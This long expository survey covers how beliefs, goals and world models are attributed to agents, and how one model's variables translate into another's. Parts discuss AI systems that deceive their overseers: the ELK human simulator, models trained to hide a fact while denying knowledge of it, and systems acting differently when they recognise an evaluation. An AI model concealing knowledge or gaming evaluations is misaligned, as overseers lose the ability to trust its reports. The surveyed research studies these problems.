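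They acknowledge that their framework leaves out part of Dennett's idea, that some attributions are more useful than others. For example, it would rarely help to say that a robot acts as it does because it believes any other action would ruin everything. Dennett's requirement that a description be shorter than the record would exclude that belief, because stating it means writing out the robot's whole policy. But the food-seeker and the food-avoider take about the same number of words to describe, so brevity gives no reason to prefer either description.

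### How the attributed beliefs update

A theorist who attributes beliefs to a device needs a rule for updating them after each action and sensor reading. McGregor and colleagues found that their test leads to a rule called value-laden filtering, in which the theorist updates the attributed beliefs on the device's action, its sensor reading, and the supposition that it has not yet succeeded. The device has no access to the success signal, and the supposition may be false. The rule differs slightly from Bayesian filtering, which revises the probabilities of the possible states of the world in light of each new observation.

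They explain the rule with an example in which an agent needs to succeed at least once and gains nothing from a second success. On the first step, the agent either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell X from Y with its sensors. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring the first in Y. Suppose that each action is certain to work in its own environment. Ordinary Bayesian filtering gives X a probability of 0.9, but the agent should still choose B. Choosing A leaves it with a 0.9 chance of succeeding at least once, while choosing B makes success certain. The optimal agent therefore acts as though it were sure of being in Y.

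A theorist who infers beliefs from this behaviour will attribute certainty about Y, although a bystander with the same evidence would consider X 90% likely. The attributed belief depends partly on which possibilities still matter to the goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible at one step, its value-laden update is permissible at the next, though usually many other attributions are too. The theorist can also rewrite the original attribution so that success can occur only once, and ordinary Bayesian filtering then works. So behaviour doesn't show which of these rules the system's beliefs follow.

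When an agent's memory is limited, a random policy can be the only optimal one among those it could follow. For example, a driver might need to take the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the right one, the best he can do without memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that value-laden filtering can fail when memory is limited.

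### Dropping the assumption of rationality

The theorist in this framework assumes that the system acts optimally but doesn't assume what it believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, instead consider an observer who knows a person's complete policy and how the person's environment really works, but not how rational the person is.

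One model represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because some planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose everyone agrees that the food is on the left with probability 0.8. The left-turning device may want food and choose the best action for getting it, want to avoid food and always choose the worst action for avoiding it, or want nothing and turn left regardless. Observing it in more mazes doesn't help distinguish these possibilities, since the observer already knows what it would do in every state.

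Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out pairs that explain nothing, because some of them are close to the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Given any compatible pair, a short program can calculate π by applying the planner p to the reward R. Another short program can then turn π into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

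If a planner p and a reward function R together fit a person's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite. This argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language that makes these basic operations short.

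They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person would be much longer than the empty ones because it would have to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict the person doesn't need to know which pair is right, but someone who wants to help does. For example, an assistant to the left-turning device wouldn't know whether to bring more food or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such an assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

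McCarthy would have rejected the reversed planner, because his criteria require fairly rational behaviour. That requirement is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs

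Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods keep the problem manageable by assuming that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions match the analyst's model of the environment. Even then, the behaviour often fits more than one reward function. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that an analyst can learn enough to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward. If beliefs can vary too, the analyst also faces the ambiguity of the left-turning device. Researchers still tend to infer beliefs and rewards separately. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates beliefs from behaviour and then infers rewards, and leaves joint inference to future work.

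Analysts usually assume that an agent understands how the world works, so they infer the wrong rewards when it doesn't. A person who underestimates gravity may crash a spacecraft while trying to land it. An analyst who assumes this person understands the physics must attribute the crash to clumsiness or an odd goal.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) reversed the usual procedure by giving people tasks with known rewards and inferring what they believed about the effects of their actions. Their model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the value the person expects from it. Q depends on the known reward and on where the person thinks the action will lead. The method searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely.

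Behaviour on a single task isn't enough to identify these beliefs. If someone is steering towards one target, their actions are consistent with believing that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with the same physics, and in some experiments also required the inferred beliefs to stay close to the real physics.

In simulations, Reddy and colleagues gave an artificial user false beliefs about a grid-shaped world. A standard method failed to recover the user's rewards when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when given the beliefs their method had inferred. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

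They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the tasks. The program inferred each player's beliefs from unassisted play, used them to work out where the player expected a control input to take the craft, and chose an action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. When they rated on a seven-point scale whether their intended actions were carried out, the average was 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

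This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs captured a pattern in the players' mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the players pictured the game in the same terms as the program. Reddy and colleagues observed that people played as if they underestimated gravity, whereas the fitted model had a slower game speed. A slower game also has weaker forces and slower motion, so both descriptions fit the same play. The model could describe a player's error only by adjusting settings of the game's own physics, with at most seven adjustable numbers for such continuous tasks. Researchers could therefore use it to find that a player had the wrong value for one of the designer's variables, but not that the player was using different variables.

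### What competence at many goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, and that an analyst can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. "World model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation to the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

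The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change, and the agent always observes the state. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can require certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such requirements, or several alternative sequences. A goal's depth is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

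Given all this, the analyst's estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.06. Raising n to 401 halves it.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.8, and the door then swings shut. The analyst asks the robot to push ten times and either open the door at most r times or open it more than r times. The robot must signal its choice by its first action. When r is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is about 68 per cent, so an optimal robot attempts that. When r is 8, the chance of at most eight openings is about 62 per cent, so the robot switches. From the switch, the analyst can infer that the median number of openings is eight in ten, and so that the probability is near 0.8, without watching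 any of the pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method for recovering a model on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but were competent on average. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

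The analyst needs those deeper goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The left-turning device reveals even less, because nobody can give it a different goal. The theorem doesn't contradict McGregor and colleagues, because Richens and colleagues' analyst knows what the agent is trying to do and that it usually succeeds in the real environment, while McGregor and colleagues' theorist assumes neither.

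### Whose states the recovered model uses

In the theorem, each goal is a set of the analyst's states and actions, and the recovered model gives probabilities for moving between those same states. Richens and colleagues describe the policy as the only input to their procedure, but the policy itself takes the analyst's states and goals as inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent divides the world as the analyst does.

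The procedure must also return the same model for any two agents with the same policy, whatever their internal states. Suppose a heating controller receives goals about the temperatures at the window and the door, translates them into an average and a difference, and plans with those. The analyst would recover transition probabilities for the window and door temperatures, just as if the controller had tracked them directly. The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction, from the agent's policy to the analyst's probabilities. McGregor and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own framework. Their attributions can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, even though someone can hold the first belief without the second.

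Richens and colleagues aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, and they do not claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. They also describe a variant that recovers something like the agent's subjective model, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model rather than in the real world. This variant allows for false beliefs, but it presupposes that the agent has a model, and the goals are still expressed in terms of the analyst's states.

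In a later extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a similar theorem for agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that δ is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Apart from its first action, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. To choose the first action, it has to know which alternative is more likely to succeed.

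The agent needs information about the designer's states because the designer set goals in terms of them. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying states, and in a world where every state looks the same, it would need to know nothing about them. Which transition probabilities an analyst could recover from an agent with goals about observations is an open problem.

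### From past behaviour to new situations

McGregor and colleagues' theorist knows how the system would respond to every possible input, and Richens and colleagues' analyst can ask about as many goals as the procedure needs. An observer with only an ordinary record of behaviour has neither advantage. Suppose the left-turning device has made a hundred trips through a dark corridor, turning left each time. This record fits a device that was seeking food, one that was avoiding food, or one with a wheel that drags to the left. Somebody then switches on the lights, and food is visible on the right. The device should now turn right if it was seeking food, and left if either of the other explanations is correct.

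Rohin Shah, who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a blog post about Dennett. Shah largely accepted Dennett's account as an explanation of what people mean by an agent. But he noted that arguments that an AI system could cause human extinction depend on predicting behaviour that no such system has shown. Attributing beliefs and goals to a system can predict its behaviour well in familiar circumstances, but that success doesn't explain why the predictions should hold in unfamiliar ones. Shah thought the arguments about extinction need other support, such as details of the system's mechanism, extrapolation from empirical trends, or an analysis of which kinds of solution its training favours.

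The post's author, jbkjr, replied that one can require an attribution to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones. The attribution would then have to mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. Shah agreed. Neither thought a good fit to past behaviour was enough. This matters in practice because trained agents can pursue an unintended goal when their surroundings change.

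Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *MA-UITD* warns that demonstrations provide little evidence about rewards in states the agents never visited, so estimates there depend largely on the analyst's choice of model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that proofs of when behaviour identifies a goal usually assume that the agent behaves the same way however the data are collected. A system that can recognise an evaluation may behave differently during one, in which case more data from evaluations would not reveal what it does elsewhere.

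## When one model of the world can be translated into another

In the warm-or-cold room, the designer's model and the system's model predicted the same sensor readings, yet nobody could compute the designer's latent variable from the system's. Other pairs of models can be translated. A designer who can't look inside the system would like to know which variables can be translated no matter which model the system uses.

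### A condition that guarantees translation

Wentworth and Lorell prove such a condition. They split the observations into two or more parts, here X₁ and X₂, which might be the readings of two sensors. Let D be the designer's latent variable and S the system's. They assume agreement on observables, meaning that both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They also assume mediation, meaning that each latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other:

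P(X₁, X₂ | D) = P(X₁ | D) P(X₂ | D), and likewise for S.

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch by seeing the first.

A latent variable is redundant if someone could work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant if any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

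Their first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable, so if S is a mediator and D is redundant, D is a function of S. To see why, suppose some value of S left D undecided between "warm" and "cold". Because S is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, so X₁ would sometimes indicate "warm" while X₂ indicated "cold". But D is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value. Each value of S must therefore determine the value of D.

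By the second theorem, under the two assumptions, the designer can guarantee that D is a function of S, whatever latent variable the system uses, if and only if D is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the first theorem, since S is a mediator by assumption. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the system may use X₁ as its latent variable, as the window model did. This always satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. The system may also use X₂ instead. A guarantee that covers both choices requires D to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

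A variable that isn't a natural latent may still be recoverable from a particular system, for instance if that system uses the same variable. But the designer can't assume this without examining the system.

### An exact example

Let T, a and b be three independent fair bits. The first sensor reports X₁ = (T, a) and the second reports X₂ = (T, b), so their reports have only T in common.

T is a natural latent. Given T, only a and b can still vary, and they are independent, so T mediates between the sensors. Either sensor is enough to determine T, so T is also redundant. The system's latent variable might be T, (T, a), (T, b), or all three bits, and the designer could recover T from any of them.

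Suppose the designer's latent variable is (T, a) instead. This is also a mediator, because it fixes the first reading. But it isn't redundant, because the second sensor carries no information about a. If the system's latent variable is (T, b), the designer can recover T from it but can only guess at a, so exactly one bit is missing. The system's predictions are no worse for this, because its model treats a as noise in the first sensor. The system can still read a off X₁ while that reading is available, but its latent variable doesn't contain a.

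Wentworth and Lorell also prove that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. The two may still consist of different quantities. For example, one could consist of two temperatures and the other of their average and difference.

### Approximate translation

Few real variables meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that tolerate error. They measure redundancy error by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about a variable after someone has seen one part of the observations. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If the mediation error is at most ε₁ and the redundancy error is at most ε₂, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

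In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias exactly mediates between the two batches. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

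They check the figure of 0.058 with a rough argument. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. Translation works in only one direction in this example, because a system that tracks the bias can almost always supply the median, but one that tracks only the median can't supply the bias.

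By the same calculation, the case for translation was weak in the warm-or-cold room, because one sensor reading leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the designer's variable, out of a possible one bit. If the designer installed nine sensors at each end of the room, each independently wrong 5.3 per cent of the time, a majority vote at either end would be wrong in fewer than one case in 20,000, leaving less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty. If the system predicts all eighteen readings as the designer does, and its latent variable explains why the two ends agree, then that variable must contain the state of the room almost exactly. The extra sensors would help much less if one draught could cause errors in all nine at the window.

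### Where the guarantee runs out

An exact natural latent exists only if each part of the observations fixes some quantity exactly and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. The original two-sensor room has none, because every combination of readings sometimes occurs. The only quantity both readings could fix is therefore a constant, which would explain nothing. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. Their example is a gas in equilibrium, where any moderately large region reveals the temperature and the details of distant regions are roughly independent given the temperature.

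The designer and the system must also divide the observations in the same way. In the example with three bits, the two sensors report four values: T, a, T again and b. Suppose the system groups the two copies of T together and puts a with b. These groups are independent, so the system needs no latent variable to explain a connection between them, and the designer is not guaranteed to find T in such a variable.

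Agreement in predictions is also a demanding assumption, even though it need only cover X₁ and X₂, because people often build a system hoping it will predict better than they can. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They are optimistic that this can be done in practice, partly because separately trained networks seem to converge on similar representations.

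### A goal stated in a discarded ontology

Translation matters most to a designer who has stated a goal in terms of one model and then lets the system replace that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learns classical physics and is meant to keep part of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

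A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate the readings instead.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one, and works this out for models with a finite number of hidden states. In such a model, each action moves the world from one hidden state to another, and each state produces sensor readings, both with certain probabilities. A function U gives the value of each state in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

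To choose φ, De Blanc also looks for a map from the old model to the new one. Taking an action in the new model should give nearly the same predicted outcome as translating the state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor predictions should match. He adds up the mismatches and uses a search program to find the two maps with the lowest total.

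He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches, the two ends mapped to the two ends, and the cells beside them mapped to the cells beside the ends. The new middle cell mapped to each of the two old inner cells with probability of about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

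This is an easy test, because the agent can see the goal. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the same map would have given full value to the fourth of the five cells and about half value to the middle one. The designer's original goal doesn't determine whether that is right. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

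De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is defined only for a narrow class of models, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, considers an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. Even a simple program that counts every carbon atom with covalent bonds to four others may fail to define this goal correctly. The designer may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately are, or may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

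The page uses AIXI as an example, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensor readings. Each explanation is an arbitrary program. The designer can interpret the program's output, which predicts the readings, but has no general rule for finding diamonds inside the program. Suppose the designer therefore restricts the agent to programs that simulate classical atoms, and writes a function that counts the right kind of carbon. The real world is quantum-mechanical, so none of these programs describes it directly. The simplest one that fits the evidence describes an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

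A sensible agent would redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Arbital reports no known general formula for doing this, and notes that the choice can involve values as well as facts. For instance, the agent would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. New physics is also a less likely cause of trouble than a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which the agent may find much earlier.

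One commenter objects that the problem arises only in the toy example, because nobody would write a definition of diamond into a real system by hand. A system that learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but it leaves open whether the system would learn the intended correspondence.

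### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give an example where learning may fail. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans would produce such footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering. The designers want to train a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

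The goal is to train a reporter that is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of these descriptions applies. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

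The designers can only train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. If those people are always right, both reporters give the same answers in training, so training doesn't favor either. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a plan fools people, which is when the designers most need the truth.

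Natural latents offer no guarantee here. If tampering leaves no trace on camera, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is not redundant across the observations. Solving the first half of the problem then depends on the predictor representing the diamond's presence anyway.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better training data. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could invent. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything people would recognise as science. Finally, people could adopt whatever model predicts best. In the worst case, that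 model has no variable for the diamond, and people can't use it to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues call this an "ontology mismatch" and the task of finding the right correspondence "ontology identification".

They also tried penalising complexity so that training would favour the direct translator. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only the connections between that model and the predictor's. But those connections may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could be simpler for a large enough predictor. Penalising computation time looked more promising because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, but they found possible failures there too.

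These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a competition for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a human simulator so scrambled that it wouldn't help to predict people, which defeats proposals to detect a simulator by its usefulness for that task. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the organisation turned to distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a tool for making this distinction as an optional part of the organisation's later programme.

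### What later work has established

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system itself considers it the most likely answer. They show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system gives the same answers under either standard, so rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty.

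The difficulty arises outside training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training, but would miss some subtler faults outside it. A system that predicts whether code is correct and a system that predicts the engineer's label will both score perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce the one that predicts the label. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the engineer's label.

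The first of these results rules out certainty, but it doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong, and it doesn't exclude methods that examine a system's internal states as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that designer and system use the same variables, so the problem arises even without an ontology mismatch. They acknowledge that, without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

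Some researchers have tried to influence how training generalises. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, labelling each evaluator's quality, and then asking for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. Nobody can supply the ideal evaluator's judgements, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly from those of weaker evaluators. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

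In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques, such as writing the opening words of a confession and letting the model continue, didn't require access to the model's internal states. Techniques that read internal states also helped, but less. This is progress on uncovering what a model conceals, but it doesn't test translation between ontologies, because the researchers chose secrets they could already state in their own words.

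Natural language autoencoders come closer to a general translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an internal state of another into a passage of English, and a second to reconstruct the state from the passage alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the states. In one test, the passage suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the passage, converted both versions back into internal states and added the difference between these states to Opus's state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

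The reward doesn't require a passage to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries to keep the passages in plain English, but they still found false claims in the passages. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such passages reveal knowledge that a model can't state when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It answered more accurately from English descriptions of its own internal states than from the original text under almost all of 32 wordings.

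That is the clearest success so far, but better reconstruction didn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but with further training the score for historical period fell even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding a state may crowd out the information an auditor wants, and point out that repeating the original text could satisfy the training objective.

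*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to describe internal states often report their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. It also describes a related system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same states more accurately. A description can identify a state without explaining what it represents.

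*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this objection to the description of a model as believing it is being tested. Experiments can confirm that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would differ in the same way. The description has to use some English phrase, and the closest one may name a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

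## Robots built to a designer's plan and robots that evolved

A designer seems able to avoid the problem of translation by programming a robot with the designer's own categories from the start. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) asked of any program that models an intelligent agent who owns the representations (the robot, its designer or an observer) and where the knowledge is. He called all such programs robots to remind researchers that they were describing things they had made.

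### Four places to put the knowledge

In classical planning, the standard approach in AI at the time, the robot's knowledge is stored in its memory. The designer describes regularities in the world and in the robot's behaviour as a map, a set of rules or a script for a familiar activity, and the program interprets these descriptions as instructions.

Stanley Rosenschein found it unsatisfactory to rely on stored descriptions, because their meaning depends on how the designer interprets them, and that interpretation can change. He wrote a formal specification of how the machine's states should vary with the states of its surroundings, and compiled it into a digital circuit. The specification might require, for instance, that a certain wire carry a signal whenever there is a wall ahead. The circuit has no description of walls to consult, because that knowledge is in the specification, which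 stays with the designer.

Philip Agre's program controls a character that kicks ice cubes at bees. It picks things out by their part in what the character is doing, so it doesn't need a map of every cube. Its term "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with" applies to different cubes at different moments, just as a thermostat's state is about whichever room the thermostat is in. Clancey thinks the knowledge lies in the robot's capacity to maintain a changing relation with its surroundings. He grants that the program may not differ much from conventional ones, since the hyphens only make explicit how to read its internal names.

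The artist Harold Cohen wanted his program AARON to produce new drawings of people standing in a garden. If he had given it descriptions of the drawings, he would have fixed in advance what it could draw. Instead, AARON generates each line by comparing the current state of the drawing with a desired one, under simple two-dimensional constraints such as finding enough space. It keeps no internal picture of the whole. A viewer sees solid figures at different depths, but these three-dimensional properties belong to the viewer's description, and it is the viewer who attributes knowledge of them to AARON.

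Cohen's account of the drawing process fits AARON, but the viewer's account of the scene does not. Cohen wrote the constraints, however, and Clancey concludes that all of these programs still embody the designer's ontology. Compiling a specification into a circuit makes it more efficient without changing the distinctions it draws. Clancey suggests that, strictly speaking, such robots react to their sensors but never perceive, because they never form new ways of seeing the world. He ends by asking how far researchers can remove the designer's commitments from the machine.

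### A robot that clears an arena

An evolutionary process can determine how a task is divided up. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) tried this with Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across with a gripper on the front. The robot had to find five small cylinders in a walled arena, pick them up and drop them outside. Six infrared sensors responded to nearby objects, and a light barrier registered whether the gripper was holding anything.

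This task is awkward because very similar sensor readings can call for opposite responses. When its gripper is empty, the robot should approach cylinders and avoid walls. When its gripper is full, it should do the reverse. Roboticists usually handled such tasks by choosing a set of basic behaviours, such as "approach" and "avoid", building or training a module for each, and adding a mechanism to select between them. Nolfi compared a division chosen by the designer with four other neural networks:

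| Controller | Structure | Genome length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sensors connect straight to the motor outputs | 256 bits |
| Hidden layer | Four extra units between sensors and outputs | 416 bits |
| Recurrent | Two extra outputs feed back in as inputs, which provides a memory | 480 bits |
| Designer's split | One module for "gripper empty" and one for "gripper full" | 480 bits |
| Emergent modules | Two modules compete for each motor output | 1,024 bits |

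The four motor outputs set the speeds of the left and right wheels and triggered picking up and releasing. In the emergent design, nobody specifies what the modules are for. Each module has one unit that computes a value for its output and another called the selector. At every step, whichever competing module has the more active selector sets the output.

Each run started from 100 networks with random connection weights. Every network controlled a simulated robot for 15 trials of up to 200 actions. Nolfi then copied each of the 20 highest-scoring networks five times, with random changes to about 1 per cent of the bits, and these copies formed the next generation. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and he did ten runs for each design.

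By the end, every design except the direct one performed well in simulation. The emergent modules improved faster, and at generation 199 they were significantly ahead of all the others. Nolfi then loaded the best controller from each run into the real robot. Seven of the 10 controllers with emergent modules cleared all five cylinders without a mistake, such as crashing into a wall or trying to grasp one. Only 1 or 2 of 10 succeeded with the other designs.

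### What the evolved modules did

"Approach" and "avoid" are part of what Nolfi calls a distal description, an observer's account of what a whole series of movements achieves. A proximal description is an account of how the robot responds to each sensory state. Keijzer (1998), in *Some Armchair Worries about Wheeled Behavior*, traces the distinction to psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik. For Brunswik, a distant object is distal, and the stimulation that reaches the animal's senses is proximal. An object can produce different stimulation on different occasions, and different objects can produce the same stimulation.

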